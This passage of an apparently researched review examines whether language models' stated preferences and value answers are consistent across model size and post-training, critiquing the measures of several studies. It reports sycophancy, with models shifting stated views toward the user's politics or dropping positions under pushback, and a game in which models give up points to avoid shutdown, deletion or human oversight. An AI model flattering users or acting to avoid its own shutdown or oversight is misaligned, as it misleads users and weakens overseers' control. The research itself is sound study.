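On this measure, Opus 4.6 could score above or below an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.4 Mini would probably still score higher than the standard GPT-5.4, but this is no longer certain. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B would still score higher than the standard GPT-5.4, though only slightly in the worst case. Flat curves therefore can't explain why GPT-5.4 scored below two much smaller models, though they might explain Opus 4.6's high score.

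### The base model's 10.1 percent

The base version of GLM-4.5 has the lowest score on the ladders, at 10.1 percent, while the hybrid assistant with reasoning off scores 79.5 percent. Ajayi and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training makes preferences more orderly. But the base model's score comes from letter probabilities rather than collected answers, and the strict test is very sensitive to this difference.

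A probability can take any value, so two steps almost never tie. If the researchers used the probabilities unrounded, a fall from 0.612 to 0.611 would fail a curve. The assistants' win rates are multiples of 0.05, and at temperature 0 most of them should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so many neighboring steps tie, and a tie passes. An assistant's underlying probabilities could dip just as often without changing its answers.

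The base model does very well on the measures that tolerate small dips. It has the second-highest isotonic R² of all 16 configurations and the second-highest share of curves with a significant rise. In an appendix, the researchers describe its trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which doesn't fit their own Jonckheere–Terpstra results. That test counts only upward trends, and 87.4 percent of the base model's curves had one. The model's preferences appear to rise along the ladder with many small dips, and the 10.1 percent may mostly reflect how the researchers measured it.

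Ajayi and colleagues also say the result strongly supports the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, from which post-training selects. A mixture alone wouldn't cause the dips, because the average win rate over all the characters falls only if some characters' own win rates fall or the wording of a step changes which character dominates. The ladder scores can't be used to distinguish these possibilities from a difference in measurement.

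### Differences between topics

The models' preferences were more orderly on some topics than on others. With reasoning off, an average of 68 percent of curves about life and species were monotone, compared with 40 percent for religion and 38 percent for personal freedom. For the standard GPT-5.4, 56 percent were monotone for life and species and 7 percent for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which are sharper on religion and freedom. They argue that noise alone would have spread the failures evenly across topics.

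The topic figures don't support this argument. Only one ladder covers religion, three cover personal freedom and four cover life and species, while 29 cover American politics and policy. One badly written ladder could produce the whole religion result. Noise also wouldn't spread evenly across topics, because it causes many falls when two options are close in value and hardly any when one option wins every time. If saving lives beats almost every rival, the curves for that topic will be flat at the top and pass.

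### Trade-offs in a points game

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied the strength of an outcome, but it counts a model whose choices don't change with that strength as lacking a coherent preference. Flat curves therefore lower a model's score instead of raising it.

In Mikaelson and colleagues' game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3, earns that many points, and is told to get as many as it can. Choosing 3 also brings a penalty with a strength from 0 to 10. The penalty is less computing power, loss of the model's latest capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion, depending on the category. A sixth category has no penalty, but choosing 2 earns free time. The game adapts an earlier one by Keeling and colleagues that used imaginary pain and pleasure. Mikaelson and colleagues worried that models in that version were reacting to the words themselves.

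They collected 50 answers at each of the 11 strengths, for eight models and six categories, which gives 48 combinations. They fitted a logistic regression to each combination to estimate how the chance of choosing 3 changes as the strength goes up. The relation was statistically significant in 23 combinations, or 47.9 percent.

Besides a significant relation, the researchers' standard of coherence requires that the share of answers for the model's main choice never change direction over the 11 strengths, and that it move either smoothly or in one large jump. The difference between low strengths (0 to 5) and high ones (6 to 10) must also be large, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread among strengths) above 0.5. They call a smooth change with d above 0.8 "adaptive" and the other passing patterns "threshold-based". Five of the 48 combinations met the standard, one adaptive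 and four threshold-based.

| Model | Categories with a significant relation (of 6) | Categories that met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | None |
| GPT-4o | 6 | Computing power |
| GPT-5 | 4 | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | Deletion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | Deletion |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | Capability limits, deletion |

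Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when there was no risk of deletion and avoided them when there was any risk, but it mostly ignored the other penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points when the risk of deletion was 40 percent or lower and avoided them when it was 50 percent or higher. It also responded to the other four penalties, but not to free time. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in every category, while Gemini 1.5 Pro never varied its choice within any category.

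Mikaelson and colleagues' conclusion that coherent preferences are rare in current models is too strong, because their standard confuses consistency with responsiveness. They place 26 combinations in their lowest tier, "no trade-off", and classify 21 of these as showing minimal change. In 14 combinations the choice shares didn't change at all. A model that always takes the points, whatever the penalty, is following the prompt's instructions, and its choices don't contradict one another.

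The standard is also difficult to meet when a model's choices change gradually. Suppose a model's chance of choosing 3 falls evenly from 100 percent at strength 0 to zero at strength 10. With 50 answers at each strength, random variation would make the share rise at least once in more than half of experiments. A model that switches abruptly avoids this problem, which may be why four of the five successes were abrupt. The 17 combinations that the researchers call weak trade-offs all had irregular patterns, but some of the effects were very large. Under capability limits, GPT-4o's choice share varied by 90 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 100.

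Another weakness of the one adaptive result, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability limits, is that the model may have been weighing up a shutdown instead. The prompt for that category defines 0 as no shutdown time and 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable, apparently by a copying mistake. When Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the game with a note that this was the final round, the result dropped to a weak trade-off, as did GPT-4o's response to reduced computing power. The three successes that involved deletion held up in the repeat. However, the repeat used only ten answers at each strength, so random variation had more influence.

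How researchers describe the strength of an outcome can also change the result. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B played the version with pain and pleasure. When researchers rated the strength of the pleasure from 1 to 10, the model gave up a point for it in 486 of 497 valid answers, but when they used words such as "mild" and "intense", it mostly took the points. Mikaelson and colleagues used only numbers.

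Their study tested leading models from three companies but didn't relate the results to size or capability. If anything, newer models in the table seem to respond to more categories than the oldest ones. The count rises from zero to six in the Gemini family and from one to five in the Claude family.

GPT-5 is the exception, with significant relations in four categories compared with six for GPT-4o. This is a poor example of a more capable model having less consistent preferences. In five of the six categories, GPT-5's fitted curve stays above 50 percent for option 3 at every strength, so GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction to maximize points. At a strength of 0, choosing option 3 brought no shutdown, yet GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown starts at about 10 percent there. GPT-4o gave up points to avoid a penalty of zero, so its greater responsiveness isn't a sign that its preferences are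 more consistent.

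## Does post-training make answers to value questions more or less consistent?

Post-training can make a model's answers to value questions less consistent, but the evidence is weaker than the published conclusions suggest. Moore and colleagues compared three large base models with the assistants built from them and found that the base models were more consistent. But their measure gives high consistency scores to models that barely favor one answer over the other, and this alone could explain the gap. Studies of moral advice and of cognitive biases also found stronger biases in assistants than in base models. These studies have a similar problem, because a model that answers almost at random shows no bias.

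### Base models against assistants

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write their questions. The full set has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, counting every rewording and translation separately. For example, the 653 questions on controversial American topics are about 130 questions in five wordings each, covering 28 topics.

Two of the researchers read the English paraphrases and removed the only three they found that changed the meaning. The researchers also asked bilingual annotators whether all the German, Chinese or Japanese versions of a question asked the same thing, but only 69 percent said yes. Some disagreement between answers in those languages may therefore be reasonable.

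The researchers compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters each, and of Yi, with 34 billion. They gave each model each prompt once, with the answer options in random order, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They then converted the letters into support for the topic or opposition to it, because "yes" can mean either. A "yes" to factory farming, for instance, counts as opposition to animal rights.

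The researchers also surveyed 165 people about the controversial American topics. Eighty-four people answered several questions on a single topic, and the other 81 answered every wording of one question per topic.

On related questions about the same topic, the Llama 3 assistant had a mean inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for its base model. Zero would mean identical answers. The human participants averaged 0.29, so by this measure both versions of Llama 3 were more consistent than people.

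The assistant and people were inconsistent on similar topics. Both gave conflicting answers about euthanasia but consistent answers about women's rights. The base model was about equally consistent on every topic.

The evidence for a reversal is weaker for paraphrases of a single question than for topics. In the October 2024 version, the text contradicts a figure caption about how Llama 3 did on paraphrases. In the abstract of the published version, Moore and colleagues keep the general claim that base models are more consistent, but they give no separate result for Llama 3.

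Moore and colleagues did not test whether their findings hold across model sizes, because smaller models had trouble giving answers in the right format. The reversal they found is about post-training, so it doesn't contradict the upward trend Mazeika and colleagues found among chat models.

### How the Jensen-Shannon divergence works

Suppose P is a model's split between support and opposition on one question, and Q is its split on another. M is the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

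JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the two answers, support and opposition. The first sum measures how badly M predicts answers drawn from P, and the second does the same for Q. With logarithms in base 2, the result is 0 for identical splits and 1 for a complete switch from certain support to certain opposition.

Take a base model that supports a carbon tax with 55 percent probability on one question and 45 percent on a related one. M is 50/50, so the first sum is

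0.55 × log₂(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.5) = 0.0756 − 0.0684 ≈ 0.007

The second sum is the same by symmetry, and so is the divergence. Now take an assistant whose support falls from 95 to 80 percent:

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Support on the first question | 55% | 95% |
| Support on the second question | 45% | 80% |
| Average support | 50% | 87.5% |
| First sum | 0.007 | 0.047 |
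| Second sum | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Divergence | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Does the more likely answer change? | Yes | No |

The assistant's score is more than five times the base model's, even though only the base model switches sides. This is partly because the assistant's support moved by 15 points instead of 10. But even a ten-point move, from 95 to 85 percent, would score 0.021, almost three times the base model's score. Near the ends of the scale, a small move is a large proportional change in the probability of the less likely answer. Here, the probability of opposition triples, from 5 to 15 percent.

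The formula is correct, because the divergence measures changes in probabilities and a fall from near certainty to 80 percent is a substantial change. But the divergence doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself.

### How much of the reversal could this explain?

In principle, this could explain the whole gap. Moore and colleagues average each split's distance from a central one, and their maximum of 0.46 matches the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. On that scale, the two models in the example would score about 0.035 and 0.084. Taking the square root reduces the assistant's disadvantage from a factor of more than five to a little over two.

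Two invented models, each answering a pair of questions, can reproduce Llama 3's actual averages:

| Invented model | Support on the first question | Support on the second question | Does the more likely answer change? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 67% | 33% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Confident | 99% | 63% | No | 0.19 |

The gap between 0.12 and 0.19 could therefore appear even if the base model kept switching sides and the assistant never did. The assistant probably does switch sides on some questions about euthanasia, but the averages can't show how much of the gap comes from changed answers and how much from changes in confidence.

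The base models' even scores across topics fit this explanation well. If a base model ignored the question and always gave the letter A a probability of 67 percent, its support would be 67 percent on about half the questions and 33 percent on the rest, because the researchers shuffled the options. Its score would be about 0.12, and it would look equally consistent on euthanasia and women's rights. Nothing shows that Llama 3's base model behaves like this, but a low and even score can't rule it out.

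The most useful addition would be a count of how often each model's more likely answer changes. Moore and colleagues have good reason not to rely on this count alone, because it treats a move from 51 to 49 percent like a move from 99 to 1. Reporting it alongside their existing measure would show whether the assistants contradict themselves more often or only vary more in confidence. The choice of measure can also put base models at a disadvantage, as it may have for GLM-4.5, whose base version scored only 10.1 percent on strict monotonicity.

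The comparison with people is weak for a related reason: a person gives one answer, which the researchers have to record as 100 percent support or opposition. Someone who answers five questions on a topic and goes against their usual side once would score about 0.27. A model that favored the same side as that person on each question, but with 80 percent probability, would score about 0.14. Llama 3's lower score therefore doesn't show that it contradicts itself less often than people do.

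Some of the assistants' inconsistency may also be sensible. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the questions within one topic may differ from each other more than those within another. If post-training helps a model draw distinctions, such as between the morality and the legality of euthanasia, it will raise topic inconsistency without making the model's views less coherent.

Another possible cause is that developers train assistants not to take sides on controversial issues, so their answers are arbitrary when they are forced to choose. If this were the main cause, letting models abstain should make them much more consistent. But when Moore and colleagues added an option such as "I don't know", the models became only slightly more consistent, and Yi became less consistent on paraphrases. The researchers couldn't trace the cause further because the developers had not released their post-training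 data.

The finding that models are more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, also needs some caution. In the English questions about the United States, "yes" means support 94 percent of the time on uncontroversial topics but 65 percent on controversial ones. A model that habitually answers "yes" would therefore look almost perfectly consistent on uncontroversial topics and contradict itself on controversial ones.

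### Answering "no" to opposite questions

A paraphrase test can't detect a tendency to favor "yes" or "no", because every paraphrase of a question calls for the same answer. To detect it, researchers have to reverse the question so that the same view calls for the opposite answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this for moral dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

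Suppose a user has learned that a friend's husband is having an affair. The user can ask "Should I tell her?" or "Should I keep it from her?" A consistent adviser who says "no" to one should say "yes" to the other. Three imaginary models show what the two questions can reveal:

| How the model answers | "Yes" to "Should I tell her?" | "Yes" to "Should I keep it from her?" | Advice to tell her, first and second question |
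|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 0%, then 100% |
| Always against acting | 0% | 100% | 0% both times |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% both times |

The first model has a yes–no bias, so its advice depends entirely on the wording. The second has an omission bias, a tendency to favor doing nothing. Only the yes–no bias is an inconsistency in this test. A model that always advises against acting gives the same advice under both wordings, and some moral philosophers would defend the view that harm through action is worse than harm through inaction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, from July 2026, splits the yes–no bias into stance, position, word and verdict.

 
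That split is useful because a model may choose "no" merely because it comes second in a list of options.

Cheung and colleagues first put 22 dilemmas to a range of models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models had a stronger omission bias than people. Unlike people, they were also biased toward answering "no", so the same model could recommend opposite actions depending on how the user worded the question. The biases appeared across different models, prompts and types of dilemma.

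To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, only the chatbot showed strong biases. Since Centaur also had further training, this suggests that the biases come from training a model to be a chatbot rather than from further training in general.

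This is better evidence of a harmful effect than the topic scores, because advice that reverses with the wording is contradictory. But it comes from one model family, and even the random model in the last row of the table shows neither bias. If Llama 3.1's base model was almost equally likely to give either answer on most dilemmas, it would look unbiased without giving more reliable advice. To settle this, researchers would need to compare how often each version reverses its advice, as well as the average size of its biases.

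### Decoys and certain gains

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, may also strengthen biases that psychologists have found in people. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) studied three of these biases, two of which are inconsistencies in preferences, in models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families.

One is the decoy effect. Suppose a model chooses between a cheap flight with a long layover and an expensive direct flight. The researcher then adds a third flight that costs as much as the direct one but has a short layover. No one should want the third flight, since the direct one is better at the same price, but adding it can increase how often the model chooses the direct flight. No random utility model can fit that result, because in such a model a new option can never raise an existing option's share of choices.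 Studies that offer only two options at a time, like that of Mazeika and colleagues, can't detect this effect.

The other is the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes. A model might prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a model that weighs outcomes by their probability should choose the same amount both times.

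The third bias, belief bias, is a tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. It concerns reasoning rather than preferences.

Itzhak and colleagues found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing Flan-T5 with T5 and Mistral-Instruct with Mistral is more informative, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in much more than instruction tuning. Here too, less random answers could explain part of the increase, since a base model that chose flights at random would show no decoy effect.

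A follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), gives instruction tuning a much smaller role. The researchers tuned different base models on different instruction datasets, swapped the datasets between models, and repeated the training with several random seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same data. Random variation in training changed the size of the biases a little, but their direction stayed the same on average.

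The two findings are compatible. Swapping datasets shows that the choice of instruction data has little influence on which biases a model has. It can't rule out that instruction tuning strengthens biases already present in the base model, because this could happen in all the tuned models regardless of the dataset. If so, the biases come from pretraining and become visible when post-training makes answers firmer.

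Neither result shows which stage of post-training matters. Researchers could test this directly on open models such as OLMo, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases versions from successive stages. They could ask each version the same questions, reverse half of them, and record the probability of each answer and which answers changed. The test could also show whether training on human approval makes a model agree with whatever the question implies, a form of sycophancy.

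### Rewording and model size

Larger models may be less sensitive to rewording, but the evidence on value questions is mostly indirect. Moore and colleagues contrast their results with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024), which found that a few models gave fairly inconsistent answers to paraphrased questions. They also cite Shu and colleagues (2023), who changed the endings of personality-test questions, for instance by adding a double space. This had large effects, but only in tests of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

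Moore and colleagues suggest that larger models may have less of this problem. In their tests, the models below 34 billion parameters favored certain answer positions, except the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. This is consistent with a benefit from size, but the studies used different questions and measures, so comparing them can't establish a trend. The Llama 3 result also shows that a small model from a newer family can avoid a bias found in older ones.

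Larger models are also no more consistent if the format of the test determines their answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined earlier work on moral dilemmas and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' judgments. Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier claims about the models' morals could not be upheld. This finding concerns how consistent models are, not how consistency differs between them, but it does mean that comparing two models requires several sets of labels, because one set may suit one model better.

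Post-training can improve consistency when developers aim for it. *RoParQ* (2025) paraphrased questions from standard benchmarks and kept those where a judge model's confidence varied with the wording. It then trained models on reasoning examples designed to make them respond to a question's meaning instead of its phrasing. After this training, small models were about as consistent as much larger models without it.

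These questions had correct answers, so the goal was easy to define. For value questions, someone has to decide which changes in wording should not affect the answer. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tests a harder case than paraphrase, using 115,000 pairs of prompts that invite opposing positions on controversies described in Wikipedia. A model that takes the invited position both times contradicts itself, even if it answers ordinary paraphrases consistently.

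"Often, we don't want perfect consistency," Moore said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, where he suggested that models could represent a range of views on contested questions. A model can do this without its answers depending on the wording. For example, a model that gave a carbon tax 60 percent support under every phrasing would express both views and still have a perfect score for paraphrase consistency.

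## Do larger models change their stated views to suit the person asking?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user seems to believe. In studies from 2022 and 2023, larger models did this more than smaller ones, which makes sycophancy the clearest candidate for inverse scaling in value-laden answers. But some released models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters now side with the user more than 90 percent of the time, so larger models have little room to do worse. And when a user objects to a position the model has already taken, larger assistants usually maintain it longer than smaller ones from the same family.

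### One question from two users

Suppose two people ask a model whether it supports or opposes a US carbon tax. One says she is a liberal teacher who wants the government to do more about climate change, and the other says he is a conservative shop owner who thinks taxes are already too high. A researcher then counts how often the model's answer matches the view of the person asking.

| How the model answers | To the teacher | To the shop owner | Answers that match the user | How often the two answers differ |
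|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always supports the tax | Support | Support | 50% | Never |
| At random | Either | Either | 50% | Half the time |
| Follows the user | Support | Oppose | 100% | Always |

The usual score is the share of answers that match the user's view, which can't distinguish a model with a steady view from one that guesses. The measure in the last column can, but it requires asking the model every question once as each of the two users.

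The score also depends on who the imagined users are. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used 300 political questions, 159 from liberal users and 141 from conservative ones. A model that always gave the liberal answer would match 53 percent of these users without adapting its answers to them.

With two possible answers, a model that follows the user on a share f of questions, and matches by luck on half of the rest, has a match rate of

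m = f + (1 − f)/2, so f = 2m − 1

A match rate of 70 percent therefore means the model follows the user on about 40 percent of questions, and a rate of 90 percent means it does so on about 80 percent.

### The early trend

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a test of whether models change their stated views to suit the person asking in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), with questions on politics, philosophy and research on language processing. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports in its summary of the results that this behavior, called sycophancy, increased with model size up to 52 billion parameters, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback didn't reduce it and sometimes increased it.

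Wei and colleagues then gave the same three sets of questions to Google's PaLM models, using 1,000 questions from each set. Average agreement with the user rose by 19.8 percent from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 percent from 62 billion to 540 billion. These appear to be percentage points. Both steps multiply the model's size by about eight, but the second raised agreement by only about half as much. Instruction tuning raised agreement at every size, by 26.0 percent for the smallest model.

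When the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompts, the models no longer favored the answers that matched it. The agreement therefore came from the user's self-description, not from views the models already shared.

Wei and colleagues saw no obvious reason for larger models to be more sycophantic, but they suggest in a footnote that such models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. A small model might not connect a complaint about high taxes with opposition to a carbon tax. If so, its low sycophancy score reflects poor comprehension, and its answers to the teacher and the shop owner may be no more consistent than guesses.

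The same researchers also tested models on absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, every instruction-tuned PaLM model except the smallest rejected these sums almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. So the lack of a correct answer can't explain all of the sycophancy in these models.

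However, the link between size and sycophancy depends on training. Wei and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned models further on examples in which a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. This lowered agreement with the user on the opinion questions by 4.7 to 10.0 percent, although none of the new examples asked for an opinion on a contested question. In preliminary experiments, they also found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT and Bard, the leading commercial chatbots of the time, so even in 2023 the trend in research models wasn't a reliable guide to the products people used.

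### Why a downward trend can turn around

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, gives more reason for caution. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the contest, gave prizes to 11 of 99 entries and propose four causes for the worse performance.

A larger model may rely more on text it has memorized than on its instructions. When told to copy a sentence containing the typo "prios", larger models more often corrected it to "priors". A model may also imitate errors common in its training text, such as faulty logic. An easier task can also distract the model from the real one. In one entry, the word "not" reversed the meaning of ordinary questions, and a model could go wrong by answering the familiar version. Finally, correct examples can mislead the model. One entry showed it several bets in which the wise choice also happened to win, then asked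 about a bet in which the wise choice lost.

None of the 11 tasks measures agreement with a user, but two of the causes could plausibly produce it. People who introduce themselves as conservative usually go on to express conservative opinions, so a model that imitates such text will continue with conservative opinions too. Guessing what the user thinks is also easier than deciding whether a carbon tax is good policy.

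Performance can follow a U shape, falling and then rising with model size, when a question contains an easier task that distracts from the intended one. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the easier task, so it scores worse than chance. A large model can do both and recognizes which one is required. This may be why six of the eleven tasks showed U-shaped trends when Google researchers tested PaLM 540B. By contrast, on one prize-winning task, which tested whether models resist instructions hidden in their input, performance first improved with size and then declined.

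PaLM 540B, which reversed the trend on those six tasks, was still the most sycophantic of the base PaLM models. The early result therefore held up better than many findings of inverse scaling, though newer models and different training could still change it.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) bears on this less directly, because its tasks have correct answers. Despite its title, the paper found that larger and more instruction-trained models were more stable when the same question was phrased differently, although some instability remained at every level of difficulty.

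Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that large models did worse than small ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7 percent), and attributes this to large models writing too much and introducing errors as they elaborate. Limiting the length of their answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26.3 percentage points and narrowed their gap with the small models from 44.2 points to 14.8. On mathematics and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones.

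The experiment is good evidence that long answers hurt the large models on many of these problems. It is weaker evidence of inverse scaling, because Hakim chose the 115 problems on which small models had done better, and some of the 1,485 problems would meet that condition by chance. Shorter answers didn't help on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the gap grew slightly. Overlong writing can't easily explain sycophancy in PaLM either, since the prompts led the model to give the letter of its answer immediately.

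### The original test on newer models

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the opinion test on three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the user.

| Model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
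| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

By the formula above, the base models followed the user on a little over 40 percent of questions and the released models on 83 to 87 percent, so post-training still increases sycophancy, as Wei and colleagues found. A model with 3 billion parameters scores within two points of models more than twice as large, so a model doesn't need to be larger to score high. But results from three models between 3 and 8 billion parameters can't show whether much larger ones are more or less sycophantic.

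The high scores are also limited because Yang and colleagues left out replies that took no clear side. If a released model usually declines to give an opinion on politics, the table describes only the times the model gave one.

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, which rewards answers that people like. Yang and colleagues argue that it is mostly in place before then, because models trained only on example answers already reach at least 85 percent of the released model's score. This comparison overstates their case, since even a model that guessed would reach more than half of that score. The increase over the base model is a better measure. In SmolLM3, the whole increase came from example answers. In OLMo 3, example answers account for only 8 of the 22 points, and almost 12 came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.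 Preference training isn't the main cause in any of the three models, though the main cause is not the same in all three.

### Opinions and identities

The original test tells the model both who the user is and what the user thinks. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They wrote 450 dilemmas about American policy, turned each into a short, neutral news item, and asked 13 models to comment. Some prompts added a political profile of the user, some an opinionated statement, and some both. A panel of three language models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

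All 13 models shifted toward the politics they inferred from the user's profile, even when the user had expressed no opinion. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users were 15.8 points apart, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the user stated an opinion and there was no profile, Llama's shifts were 10.3 points apart, while Kimi moved slightly away from the user's opinion. Across the 13 models, those that shifted more in response to profiles tended to shift less in response to stated opinions, with a correlation of −0.76 between the two rankings.

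Fu and colleagues didn't compare models by size, so their finding doesn't show whether sensitivity changes as models get larger. But it matters for interpreting trends across model sizes, because a larger model could become less sensitive to the user's opinions and more sensitive to the user's identity, and a test that combines the two would hide the change.

### Objecting to an answer the model has given

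Another kind of test gives the model a position and checks whether the model abandons it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used short moral stories, including one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

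At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark, which applied no pressure. To avoid counting this ordinary instability as sycophancy, Huang and Cai subtract the rate after neutral remarks from the rate after opposing opinions. In the finished OLMo 3 7B base model, the difference was 54 percentage points.

Huang and Cai measured 741 versions of models from 30 training histories. Most yielded to users before post-training began. Post-training then changed the effect of an opposing opinion by a median of 11 points, up in some models and down in others. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect fell with training as an ordinary assistant and rose with training as a reasoning model. These results are compatible with the large increases that Yang and colleagues found, because dropping a planted verdict and siding with a user from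 the start are different behaviors.

Models with similar averages can also have very different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant were both built from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. In the peanut story, the opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's assistant. The study includes models with up to 70 billion parameters but doesn't isolate the effect of size, since data and training methods changed along with it.

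*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) compares models of different sizes. In its debate test, the model has to defend an assigned position while the user repeats the same objection without giving reasons. In another test, the user asks a question that assumes a stereotype, for example about a religion or a profession, and defends it over several turns. The score is the average number of turns, out of five, that the model lasted before it gave way.

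| Assistant | Turns held in the debate | Turns held against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 2.36 |

Larger models lasted longer in both families and on both tests, the opposite of the early trend. But the debate result is less relevant to preferences than it looks. The researchers chose the position and told the model to maintain it, so a larger model may do better just because it follows instructions more reliably. *FIGS* (2026) adds that the user never offers a valid reason to change sides, so the test can't distinguish a model with good judgment from a stubborn one.

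The stereotype test is closer to a real moral disagreement, and the gains from size there are small. Qwen2.5 72B has ten times as many parameters as the 7B model but lasted only 0.6 turns longer. Gemma 2 9B lasted longer than both of the largest models in the table, so model family mattered more than size. Post-training also seems to have weakened resistance in the Qwen and Llama families, whose base models all lasted longer than the assistants of similar size. Gemma's base model gave way sooner than its assistant.

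In the debate test, post-training also made models more likely to give up their positions, but mainly small models. After the first objection, the 7B Qwen base model kept its position in 71 percent of cases and the 7B assistant in 15 percent. At 72B, the base model did so in 89 percent of cases and the assistant in 100 percent. Hong and colleagues note that base models tend to repeat the same output from turn to turn, so some of their apparent firmness may be repetition.

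### Why larger models may resist more

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) suggests an explanation, based on tests of 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on factual questions. It defines a model's margin as the log odds of the true answer against a false one. A user who endorses the false answer lowers this margin, and the model's answer changes only if the drop is larger than the original margin.

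Suppose the push is 3. A model with a margin of 2 gives the true answer a probability of 88 percent before the push and 27 percent after it, so its answer changes. A model with a margin of 4 goes from 98 to 73 percent and keeps its answer. Both models are equally sensitive to the user, but the second started out more certain.

Larger instruction-tuned models had a wider margin and a slightly weaker push, and they changed their answers less often. In base models, the margin grew more slowly with size, the push became slightly stronger, and the rate of changed answers showed no clear trend. Below about 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning didn't reliably help, and when it made results worse, the effect was often large.

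If value questions work the same way, more capable models should be harder to talk out of a position, because Mazeika and colleagues found that they make firmer choices. The results by Hong and colleagues fit this. But a contested question has no true answer for a model to be certain about, and if the model only slightly favors the carbon tax, even weak pressure from the shop owner could change its answer. The results on facts therefore shouldn't be applied to political questions without a test.

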